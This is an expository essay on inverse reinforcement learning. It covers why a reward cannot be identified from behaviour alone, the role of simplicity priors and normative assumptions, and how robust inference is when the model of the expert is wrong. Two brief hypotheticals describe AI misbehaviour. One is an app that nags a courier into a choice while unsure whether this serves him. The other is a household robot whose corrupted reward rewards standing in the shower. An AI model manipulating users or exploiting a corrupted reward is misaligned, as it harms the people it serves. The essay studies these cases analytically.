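This holds in every environment. If (p, R) explains the courier's choices on the old roads, on the new ones and after an accurate traffic report, then so does (−p, −R). No experiment can determine the scale of a reward either. That ambiguity is harmless, but confusing R with −R reverses the ranking of all policies.

More environments still help an observer who has already narrowed down the planners. If she considers only planners with a positive β that stays the same everywhere, she can learn from the bypass just as before.

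A further difficulty arises when the environment can change the expert. For example, a dispatch app might either leave the courier alone or nag so effectively that the courier takes B every morning. One compatible pair describes a rational courier who prefers A when left alone and B when nagged. Another describes a courier who always prefers A but whose judgement is overridden by the nagging. Both pairs predict every choice, but nagging serves the courier well only if the first pair is right.

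Armstrong and Mindermann show that an app unsure which of the two descriptions is correct may choose to nag even if it thinks the first is unlikely. Suppose A is worth 0.1 to the courier and B is worth nothing, except that under the first description B is worth 1 to a nagged courier. If the app assigns that description a 20% probability, nagging has an expected value of 0.2 and leaving the courier alone has a value of 0.1.

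### What ignorance of the reward can cost

Knowing nothing about the reward, a learner might still hope to find a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. That paper is about agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that registers a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. If any corruption is possible, the shower may be worthless and baking cakes valuable, or the other way round. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the human's policy as a corrupted signal of the same kind. For any policy π that the learner follows,

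max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)(s).

The left-hand side is the most the learner could lose, and the right-hand side is half the most anyone could lose with any policy.

The factor of one half comes from pairing a reward with its negative. Let R* be the reward with the widest gap between the value of the best policy, M, and the value of the worst, m. If the learner's policy has value G under R*, its regret is M − G. Under −R*, the worst policy becomes the best, with value −m, and the learner's policy has value −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

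For a learner that chooses one morning's route for the courier, the largest possible regret is 2, the difference between rewards of 1 and −1. If the two routes have those rewards, a learner that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1, whichever route is better. A learner that concludes from β = −1 that the courier wants B, and chooses B, has a regret of 2 if the courier wants A. The bound of one half therefore describes the most cautious learner possible, and a learner that confidently maximises the wrong reward can have twice as much regret.

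The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar theorem about the proportion of attainable value that a policy loses. The theorem requires only that the set of candidate rewards contain enough rewards along with their inverses. Every policy then loses at least half of the attainable value under at least one reward in the set.

These are worst cases, and an observer with any opinion about the courier's planner does not face them. A reviewer of an earlier draft for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2018, also thought the bound added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, and advised giving more weight to the argument about simplicity.

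### Three explanations that fit too easily

Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems, since they show that a method that assumes nothing has no guarantee of working. The usual remedy is Occam's razor. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but a scientist who favours simple curves can still make good predictions. Perhaps the observer should likewise favour simple planner-reward pairs.

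Armstrong and Mindermann reply with three pairs that one can build from any policy π:

- The indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward, together with a reward of zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward R_π that gives 1 for whatever the expert does in each state and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with −R_π.

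All three pairs are compatible with π, but they are useless to someone who wants to help the courier. With a zero reward, any route is as good as any other. A helper who maximises R_π will copy the courier's 100 choices, including any mistakes, and a helper who maximises −R_π will take B on the 73 mornings when the courier took A, and A on the other 27. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate.

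### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of x. The argument that the degenerate pairs are simple has two steps.

For any compatible pair (p, R), a program that produces the pair can also produce the policy π with one more instruction, which applies the planner p to the reward R. If a is the length of that instruction in bits, then K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.

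A few instructions turn the policy π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, they only need to define a planner that ignores its input and returns π, and pair it with a zero reward. If these instructions take at most b bits, each degenerate pair has complexity at most K(π) + b.

So a degenerate pair is at most a + b bits more complex than any compatible pair, including the simplest one and the true one. If the simplest pair for the courier took 1,000 bits and the extra instructions took 50, no degenerate pair would take more than 1,050.

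The argument depends on the extra instructions being short, and this depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the courier's true planner and reward, and every other pair takes a million symbols. Converting from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be as large as one likes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which a short program can do six things:

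- attach a zero reward to a planner;
- attach the greedy planner to a reward;
- apply a planner to a reward;
- negate both halves of a pair;
- turn a policy into the planner that always returns it;
- turn a policy into the reward for following it.

More exactly, a language is c-reasonable if the combinations of these operations that they use add no more than c bits to any pair. This restriction is fair. The greedy planner, for instance, needs only a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one so far, which takes a line or two in most programming languages.

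In a c-reasonable language, the pair that negates both planner and reward, (−p, −R), differs in complexity from (p, R) by at most c. Even if the observer finds the pair that correctly describes the courier's planner and reward, another pair of about the same complexity assigns the courier the opposite reward.

How much Occam's razor still helps depends on the size of c. The usual simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. If the two minus signs add 10 bits, the observer would think it far more likely that the courier wants A. The NeurIPS reviewer had a related worry and asked for an upper bound on the constant in the draft, because the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with it.

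But this reassurance is fragile, because the language determines which pair carries the minus signs. Control engineers often write a problem as minimising a cost. In a language built around minimisation, the anti-rational planner has the shorter description, so the same rule would favour the courier who wants B. An observer who used that language and took the second half of the pair as the courier's reward would be confident, by 10 bits, in a reward with the wrong sign.

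### What remains a conjecture

The degenerate pairs are nearly the simplest, but the pair that people would endorse, with sensible goals and recognisable human failings, might be just as simple. Occam's razor would then give the observer no reason to prefer the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the endorsed pair's complexity is well above the minimum. They present this as a conjecture because they cannot define the endorsed pair formally, and they remark that a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

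They first argue that such a pair has to contain a lot of information. In experiments on anchoring, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security number changed what they would pay for goods. To describe such a person, the planner has to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner and reward would also imply a great deal of numerical detail about how far the person falls short of full rationality in every possible situation. That detail is trivial in the degenerate pairs, because the expert is always right or always wrong.

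They then argue that much of this detail is not in the policy. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about which answer is rational in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people depart from expected utility theory. Some changed their minds after hearing arguments. The order of questions can also change what people report about their own values. A pair that reflects someone's judgement of the courier therefore also contains information about the person judging.

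Finally, they point out that philosophers, economists and, more recently, machine-learning researchers have been looking for a simple way to infer people's goals from their behaviour, but none has found one.

In the earlier draft, the claim that the endorsed pair is much more complex than the policy was a formal assumption. The NeurIPS reviewer called it strong and unjustified, but accepted it as reasonable after the authors explained it.

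These arguments support the conjecture less than they seem to. A very detailed object can still come from a short program, as the first million digits of √2 do. Suppose that the shortest program for reproducing the courier's behaviour works by computing what the courier wants and then applying the courier's failings. The endorsed pair would then be about as simple as any pair could be. The indifferent planner has to contain some program for the policy, and that program would contain the endorsed pair. To establish the conjecture, one would have to show that a program shorter than the endorsed pair can produce the policy, and the complexity of human bias does not show that. The long failure to find a simple method is also weak evidence, because nobody has been searching through programs in order of length.

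The argument also resembles one that would undermine physics. One can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in degenerate ways, such as empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens, but few people conclude that physicists should stop trusting simple laws.

The two cases differ, though, because a physicist can test the same law on many earlier and later states in the record, while a courier's planner operates on one reward, which nobody ever sees. A researcher could get into a position like the physicist's by watching the same planner pursue several rewards that she knows. This is one of the ideas behind attempts to learn the planner from data, such as Shah and colleagues' *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019).

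The conjecture may well be true, but it remains open. Even if it is false, the observer still has to deal with the negated pair, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it has nearly the same complexity as the pair it negates.

### Other ways of preferring one explanation

A brain has to act in real time, so perhaps the observer should favour explanations that run quickly as well as short ones. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the running time to the length of the program and one that adds its logarithm. The indifferent planner does well on both, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy planner also needs to run the courier's policy π only once if it can read the program that computes the reward and detect that it merely checks actions against π. Otherwise, it has to compute π once for A and again for B to find the action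 that R_π rewards.

Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help, because a zero reward is as simple as a reward can be and the greedy planner is very short. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it could still allow a hybrid that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann complain that most such proposals come from a wish to escape the theorem, not from any understanding of planners and rewards.

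A more principled idea is to treat apparent biases as the best use of limited computing power in the kind of environment where humans evolved. This would greatly restrict the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that it seems extremely hard to do in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly evolution's goals.

### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano had raised a similar worry earlier, without the theorems, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). His "easy" problem is to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered the problem wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

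Christiano argues that if a machine only has to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. A machine that follows a perfectly accurate model of the courier will take A on 73 days and B on 27, so it will never do better than the courier. To improve on the courier, the machine must discard part of the courier's behaviour, and it can identify that part only with a model of the courier's mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair".

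We can't choose an error model by its predictive accuracy, because treating the 27 trips by B as mistakes predicts the same behaviour as treating the 73 trips by A as mistakes. He also doubts that describing human imperfections would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

Christiano accepts that IRL already works in narrow domains where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is roughly right, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that it will work for designing a city or running a company. This distinction is more useful than the theorem's treatment of all experts alike, whether couriers or city planners, because in practice people know far more about what makes a good drive than about what makes a good city.

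Christiano also considers the possibility that progress in cognitive science will show the question to be badly posed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a related doubt. It disputes that people approximately maximise expected utility, that a reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately capture their values. It points to values that people cannot weigh on a single scale and to preferences that they construct as they go. If these objections are right, some policies have no true pair, and the observer's problem is not only a lack of evidence.

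### How people manage it

People infer one another's goals all the time. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can do this even from failed actions, and so can help someone who is about to make a mistake. People also often reach the same judgements. For example, almost everyone who hears about anchoring calls it a bias, and hardly anyone suggests that people value paying prices close to random numbers.

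Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. The inference is sound if people could otherwise rely only on behaviour and simplicity. But the shared assumptions could still be wrong, since people could all misjudge the courier in the same way.

Armstrong's *Normative assumptions: regret* defines a normative assumption as one that favours one planner-reward pair over another when both produce the same policy, so no observation of the policy can test it. For this reason Armstrong regards such assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward rather than a method for discovering it. Someone who believes there is a fact about what the courier wants could accept all the mathematics but hold that the assumption may be false.

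His main example is the assumption that people's expressions of regret are accurate. A person receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, says "I'm happy with my gift" after getting the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" after getting the phone. Let α be how much more the person values the sword than the phone. The person may also simply like saying one thing or the other, so let β be the general reward for claiming to be happy, γ an extra reward for claiming it after the sword, and δ the same after the phone. (This β has nothing to do with the Boltzmann one.)

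A fully rational person who behaves like this must have β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0. For a fully anti-rational person, both inequalities are reversed. Neither case constrains α, because the person never chose between the gifts. Adding the assumption about regret gives α ≥ 0, so the person prefers the sword. But the person could still be anti-rational, wanting the sword and wanting to lie about it but failing at lying.

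Further behaviour can now provide evidence about what the person wants. If the person can influence which gift arrives and consistently tries to get the sword, the simplest remaining explanation is that they are rational and want it. A planner that is rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech is still possible, but it is more complicated. Preferring the simpler explanation helps here because the assumption about regret has already tied α to something observable.

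The same assumption would determine the sign of the courier's Boltzmann β. If the courier regularly says "I should have taken A" after a morning on B, then A is the preferred route. The log-odds of 1 then imply that β is positive, but they still don't determine its size. To find the size, the observer might also assume that the courier correctly judges what switching routes is worth in money. If the courier would pay at most 50 cents to switch from B to A, the difference in reward is €0.50 and β is 2 per euro.

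### Choosing the assumptions

Other assumptions concern which features of a situation can matter to a person. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong compares three versions of an experiment in which people change what they will pay. In the first, they have heard a random number; in the second, the seller has insulted or complimented them; in the third, the seller has done so while broadcasting the exchange to the world. He would call the change a bias in the first version, perfectly rational in the third, and somewhere in between in the second.

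We treat these cases differently because we think public humiliation is relevant to what people value and random numbers in a quiet room are not. An observer could apply the same judgement to the courier. If the courier tends to take B on sunny mornings, she might attribute this to a taste for the scenery and include it in the reward. If the courier tends to take B after passing a poster showing a large letter B, she would probably attribute this to the planner.

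Even requiring preferences to be consistent is an assumption of this kind. Economists often show that a bias is irrational by constructing a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the person poorer. A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that someone might enjoy making the trades, in which case the money they lose pays for entertainment.

None of these assumptions holds without exception. Regret about a present is less believable when the person is talking to a beloved relative who has just given it to them. If the observer has to list every context in which regret is accurate, the assumption becomes complicated, and she can no longer use simplicity to separate biases from values. She could ask people when their regret is genuine, but she would then need a reason to believe their answers. In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong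 adds that programmers who correct an "error" in a value-learning system are often putting in their own preferences.

A limit on the number of errors, such as a declared bound on the expert's suboptimality, has to be of the right kind to help, though assuming one sounds more neutral. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can do almost as badly as possible even when it knows that at most two of its states give a false reward signal. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its long-run regret can be 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. The agent settles in the state that looks best and cannot learn that this state is one of the two.

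The observer does much better if it can learn about the same state from different places. Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and the reports from both states agree on the reward of each. At least one state's reports are true, so both rewards must be as reported. A limit on errors is therefore more useful when the observer has independent evidence about the same reward.

### Looking inside the expert

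All of these theorems concern an observer whose only evidence is the policy. She can get evidence they don't cover by looking at how the courier makes decisions. Asking the courier questions is not enough by itself, because answering is one more action and so part of the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting as though he does. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she is probably behind. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call.

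If Alice were a computer program, anyone could tell what she wanted by reading her code. One version of the program computes her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other computes it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

This assumes that the variable called "chance of winning" really stood for her chance of winning. A brain has no labelled variables, so deciding which activity in it represents a belief, a desire or an error requires further assumptions. These may be better than the assumptions available to somebody who sees only the policy, since they have to fit much more evidence, but the theorem neither supports this nor rules it out. Armstrong's later research agenda starts from this kind of internal evidence. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the agenda as collecting simple comparisons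 between outcomes, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time, and combining them into a single utility function, giving priority to preferences about preferences.

### How much each assumption gives

Recent work has mostly assumed something about the expert and then studied how much of the reward can be inferred. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an expert who is still learning, and assumes only that it has "no regret", meaning roughly that its average shortfall against the best behaviour shrinks towards zero over time. This excludes the negated reward, because an expert who kept choosing the worse route would have regret. In general, though, an observer can infer only the preferred action in each state. If the courier gradually stopped taking B, the observer could conclude that A is better but not by how much. Under the stronger assumption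 of Boltzmann-rationality, the same paper bounds the error in the whole inferred reward, and the bound depends on how often the learner visits each state.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers both what language models value in repeated games and how imperfectly they plan. The same preferences can give an action different values depending on how far ahead the language model looks and what it expects its partner to do, so the method must specify a form for the utility and a model of the planning. Given these specifications, the data can determine both the preferences and the planning. The specifications serve the same purpose as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

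The planner can also hide what the expert believes. The courier with a false belief about the traffic on A may be perfectly rational given that belief. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of partial identifiability from rewards to world models, which include both how an agent thinks its surroundings work and what it finds rewarding. The aim is to work out which actions remain possible in a new situation, given the agent's past behaviour, rather than to find the one true model. For this courier, that would mean treating both staying on A and switching to B as possible until a further assumption, or the courier's next trip, ruled one out.

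## Proofs about an expert with a systematic bias

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern an observer who considers any account of the expert's mistakes. Most observers can be more specific about those mistakes. Psychologists have found, for example, that people give too much weight to whatever is immediate and underestimate the inertia of moving objects. Systematic biases like these push choices in a particular direction and can make the worse of two options the more common choice, which Boltzmann noise never does when β is positive.

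An observer who knows the expert's bias exactly can build it into her model of the expert's behaviour. She then faces much the same ambiguity as with a noisy expert, and in some simulations the bias even helps her infer the reward. The problem is harder if her model of the bias is wrong. The published theorems on this case seem to contradict one another, since some imply that a small error in the model does little harm and others that it can ruin the inference.

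### A known bias: hyperbolic discounting

An exponential discounter gives a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ. A hyperbolic discounter gives it the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a higher k means more impatience. With k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so a one-step delay halves the weight of a reward due now but reduces the weight of a later reward by a smaller proportion. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a large body of research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people and other animals better than exponential discounting does.

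Their example is a gym membership, with k = 1. Joining costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. Going home is free at any point. Before joining, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so it beats going home. Once the customer has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. The rewards are the same as before, but the customer's preference has reversed. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

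It is therefore unclear what "optimal" means for this customer. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of expert:

- A resolute customer sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, and so joins and exercises.
- A naive customer always follows the plan that looks best at the moment, without foreseeing a change of mind, and so joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated customer foresees going home, and so never joins.

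They define a Boltzmann version of each of the three kinds of customer, in which actions that customer considers better are more likely. They leave open which kind best describes people.

The sophisticated customer never joins a gym, and would behave the same way if the benefits were worth only 15. But to a patient exponential discounter with γ = 0.9, the plan is worth about 8.9 with the original benefits and about −3.3 with benefits of 15. An observer who sees only that the customer never joins therefore can't tell whether the customer should.

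Noisy choices reveal more about the reward, as they did for an exponential discounter. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of a naive or sophisticated Boltzmann expert determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. Like ordinary potential shaping, it changes the value of all the actions in a state by the same amount. It has no simple formula, but one can calculate it backwards from the last step. The proofs cover only tasks that are certain to end, because the hyperbolic weights sum to infinity, so an endless task could have infinite value.

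The remaining ambiguity does not affect predictions of what this expert will do in the same environment. It does affect what a more patient person with the same reward would do. Suppose the courier discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and reaches the bridge on route A one step after setting out. Here are two rewards the courier might have:

- Setting out on A is worth 1 more than setting out on B, and nothing else matters.
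- Setting out on A is worth 6 more than setting out on B, but leaving the bridge costs 10.

At the depot, the second reward makes A better by 6 − 10/2 = 1, as the first does, and the courier has no choice at the bridge. With β = 1, the courier therefore takes A on 73 per cent of days under either reward. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, however, A is better by 1 under the first reward and worse by 3 under the second, since 6 − 9 = −3. So an observer who knows the courier's bias perfectly still cannot tell which route is optimal under exponential discounting.

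This can happen in almost any environment. According to Skalse and Abate's theorem, it is enough that the expert's actions affect which state comes next and that the expert discounts the next step by a factor different from the γ used to judge the outcome. Choosing γ = 0.5 matches the courier's discounting at the first step but doesn't remove the problem, because the two still differ at the second. A cost of 4 now and a gain of 15 two steps later are together worth −4 + 15/3 = 1 to the courier, but −4 + 15/4 = −0.25 at γ = 0.5.

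The argument also applies beyond hyperbolic discounting. If a courier discounts exponentially at γ = 0.5, the observer is left with the same doubt about what would be best at γ = 0.9. The problem is more pressing with a hyperbolic discounter because the courier's own standard changes during the day, so the observer cannot just adopt it. If the observer judges by a patient standard instead, she makes a normative assumption.

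### A bias the observer has missed

Skalse and Abate argue that nobody will ever have an exactly correct model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour, since that would mean answering many of the main questions in cognitive science. The observer's model will therefore leave out something that may matter a great deal.

Return to the courier with a false belief about the traffic. Let β = 1, and suppose that the belief makes the courier overrate A by 2. The courier's choices depend on how good the routes seem, so

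log-odds of A = (true reward of A − true reward of B) + 2.

The observed log-odds are 1, so the true difference is −1. The courier takes A on 73 days in 100 but would be better off taking B.

An observer who assumes the courier's beliefs are accurate leaves out the 2 and concludes that A is better by 1. If she then sends the courier by A every day, the courier loses 1 per day compared with always taking B. Without her help, the courier would lose only 0.73 per day on average. More data will not reveal her mistake.

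If the courier overrated A by only 0.5, A's true advantage would be 0.5. The observer would overestimate that advantage but still recommend the right route. The recommendation becomes wrong once the overrating exceeds 1.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors are harmless. Suppose that the true reward is R* and that the expert turns rewards into behaviour by a rule g, so the observer sees the policy g(R*). She assumes a different rule f and settles on some reward R_H that fits, meaning that

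f(R_H) = g(R*).

An observer's model f of the expert is robust to misspecification with the expert's actual behaviour g if every reward she could infer from that behaviour using f is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is. The definition also requires that she would have inferred an equivalent reward if f had been correct, and that g never produces a policy that is impossible under f.

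Two rewards are equivalent in a weak sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The weak sense is enough for finding the best policy, but the stronger one is needed for choosing among the other policies when the best is unavailable.

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification, even in the weaker sense. In its most informative version, the expert uses every optimal action and no others, so each possible pattern of actions belongs to exactly one class of rewards with the same optimal policies. If an expert departs from the model under some reward, the observer sees a pattern that belongs to a different class and infers a reward from that class.

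The Boltzmann-rational model does much better. In the weaker sense, it tolerates any rule under which the expert takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. Suppose a courier takes the better route on 60 per cent of days, however much is at stake. The Boltzmann model is quite wrong about this courier, and the observer will always infer a difference of about 0.4 between the routes, but she will correctly identify the better one. The model tolerates many kinds of erratic expert, but not the courier with the false belief or anyone else whose bias makes a worse action the most common one.

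In the stronger sense, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and only if β is wrong by the same factor in every state, so that the error just rescales the reward. Suppose the courier is alert on weekdays, with β = 2, and tired on Saturdays, with β = 0.5. The right route is worth 0.5 more than the wrong one on a weekday and 1 more on a Saturday. The log-odds of choosing the right route are then 1 on weekdays and 0.5 on Saturdays. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout will think that a weekday's choice matters twice as much as a Saturday's, when it actually matters half as much. She still knows the best route for each day, but if she can help on only one day, she'll choose a weekday, when her help would be worth more on a Saturday.

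The maximum-entropy model is similarly robust to a wrong weight λ on entropy and, in the stronger sense, to no other error. Its robustness in the weaker sense has no simple description, because a maximum-entropy expert may often take a suboptimal action to keep more choices available later.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even in the weaker sense. Skalse and Abate find the result about the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely work out afterwards which one the expert used.

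### Why a slightly wrong discount factor can matter

The proof relies on potential shaping, which cancels only at the discount factor that went into it. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor γ₁ and the right one is γ₂. If one state has a potential of X, entering it earns an extra γ₁X and leaving it one step later costs X. At γ₂, each visit therefore changes the total by

γ₁X − γ₂X = (γ₁ − γ₂)X,

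discounted to when the visit happens. However close the two discount factors are, the observer's data allow an X large enough to make this amount outweigh everything else.

For example, let the courier's discount factor be 0.91 and the observer's guess be 0.9. The true reward for setting out on A is 1 more than for B, and nothing else affects the reward. With a potential of 200 at the bridge, the observer may infer a reward of 181 for setting out on A and −200 for leaving the bridge. With the observer's discount factor of 0.9, this makes A better by 181 − 180 = 1, so it fits the courier's choices perfectly. With the courier's factor of 0.91, it makes A worse, because 181 − 182 = −1.

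A similar trick works when the observer is wrong about the dynamics. It moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the expected reward the same under the observer's model. Suppose the observer thinks that A is jammed on 50 per cent of mornings, but the courier knows the true figure is 51 per cent. The observer can add 100 to the reward for a clear road and subtract 100 for a jam without affecting the fit, because the changes average to zero at 50 per cent. At 51 per cent they average −2, which again turns an advantage of 1 into a disadvantage of 1.

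The theorem compares both rewards at a single discount factor, so it is less damaging in practice than it sounds. If the observer infers a reward at 0.9 and also plans at 0.9 on the same roads, she will correctly send the courier by A. In general, if her model of the expert as optimal or Boltzmann-rational is wrong only about the discount factor, the error cancels out when she uses the same factor for inference and planning, because the actions the expert takes most often also come out as best in her calculation. The error matters when she later corrects the discount factor, gives the reward to someone with a better estimate of it, or reads the reward as a description of what the courier cares about.

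### How wrong the reward can be

Skalse and Abate (2023) treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, so a trivial difference counted the same as a complete reversal. They presumed that nearly correct discount factors and dynamics would lead to roughly correct policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance and found no such guarantee.

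The distance between two rewards, a "STARC metric", runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, one replaces each reward with the smallest reward that differs from it only by potential shaping and by shifting reward between next states, then rescales the result to length one. The distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

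An observer whose discount factor is even slightly wrong cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two standardised rewards. This holds for every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged. The same limit applies when the dynamics are even slightly wrong, for every model that shifting reward leaves unchanged. All three standard models are in both groups. Estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so an observer of people can expect to have the discount factor at least slightly wrong.

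Another of their theorems concerns small errors of any kind in the policy, including those from a finite sample of choices. If any reward is possible, no continuous behavioural model guarantees that a small change in the policy leads to a distance below 1. For example, a courier who takes A on 50.1 per cent of days slightly prefers A, and one who takes it on 49.9 per cent slightly prefers B. Their policies are nearly identical, but their rewards are exact opposites.

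This result is also less serious than it looks. With β = 1, the choice of route changes these couriers' reward by only 0.004, so recommending the wrong one loses them almost no reward. The STARC metric doesn't reflect this because it rescales every reward to the same length. But the observer can't dismiss the error unless she knows β, because the couriers may be careless rather than nearly indifferent.

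### Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's two theorems

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, such as reward weights, and assume that exactly one value of θ best fits the data under the true model of the expert. The observer picks the θ that makes the observed choices most probable under her own model. The error in the reward is the squared distance between her θ and the true one.

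They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the actions the expert takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the modelled one. It is zero if the model is exactly right.

Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, a small error in the model of the expert can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model and any finite set of observations, there is an expert whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's in every state and under every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Each observed action is also the one that this expert was most likely to take.

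The proof constructs an expert with a strong bias towards exactly the actions in the data. In one example, actions and θ both lie between 0 and 1, and higher values of θ favour higher actions. The observer sees a single action at 1 and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is actually close to 0. The expert generally prefers low actions, but when θ is below 0.001, it is a billion times more likely than it otherwise would be to choose an action in a tiny interval around the observed one. Because the interval is so narrow, this bias barely affects the KL divergence.

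Hong and colleagues rightly consider such an expert unlikely to exist. The quirk has to fit data already collected. The observed action is "most likely" only in that it has the highest probability density, and the interval is so narrow that the expert would hardly ever choose an action inside it. A second batch of data would almost certainly look different. The construction also fails for a courier choosing between two routes, because there is no narrow interval of actions in which to place the quirk.

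The second theorem gives a guarantee under a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires that, for every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability curves downwards as θ varies, by at least some amount c everywhere. The likelihood then has one peak and falls away from it at a guaranteed rate. Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the KL divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states that the expert visits.

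The printed proof has a gap, because it drops a term as though it were a KL divergence, which can't be negative, when the term need not be one. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let L(θ) be the average of −ln(modelled probability) over the expert's choices, and let θ̂ be the value that minimises it. Strong log-concavity means that L rises by at least (c/2) × (squared distance from θ̂). At the true value θ*, then,

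(c/2) × (squared error) ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ̂).

The right-hand side equals the KL divergence of the model at θ* minus its divergence at θ̂. The second divergence cannot be negative, so the difference is at most D. This argument requires log-concavity only for the observer's model and makes no assumption about the shape of the expert's real behaviour.

For the courier, let θ be the reward of A minus that of B, and suppose the observer considers values of θ between −2 and 2. The curvature of the Boltzmann model is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. Its minimum over this range, reached at the ends, is c ≈ 0.105. If the courier overrates A by 0.2, the true θ is 0.8 and D is about 0.004. The bound on the squared error is then about 0.08, so the estimate of θ can be off by at most 0.28. It is actually off by 0.2. If the courier overrates A by 2, the true θ is −1, D is about 0.46 and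 the bound is 8.8, which allows an error of almost 3. The actual error is 2, so the observer infers that A has the higher reward when B does.

The bound is linear in D only for the squared error, although Hong and colleagues call it linear. To make the guaranteed error in the reward ten times smaller, the observer has to make the divergence a hundred times smaller.

### False dynamics and myopia

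Hong and colleagues connect this bound to particular biases by studying an expert who follows the maximum-entropy rule but with false dynamics or the wrong discount factor. One such bias is the illusion of control, in which people underestimate how random their surroundings are. Hong and colleagues model it by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. With n = 2, someone who faces two outcomes with probabilities of 70% and 30% thinks they are about 84% and 16%.

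If the believed and assumed dynamics differ by at most Δ for any state and action, adding up the differences over all next states, then

D ≤ 2|A|R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible size of a reward. For a myopic expert with discount factor γ* and an observer who assumes γ̃,

D ≤ 2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

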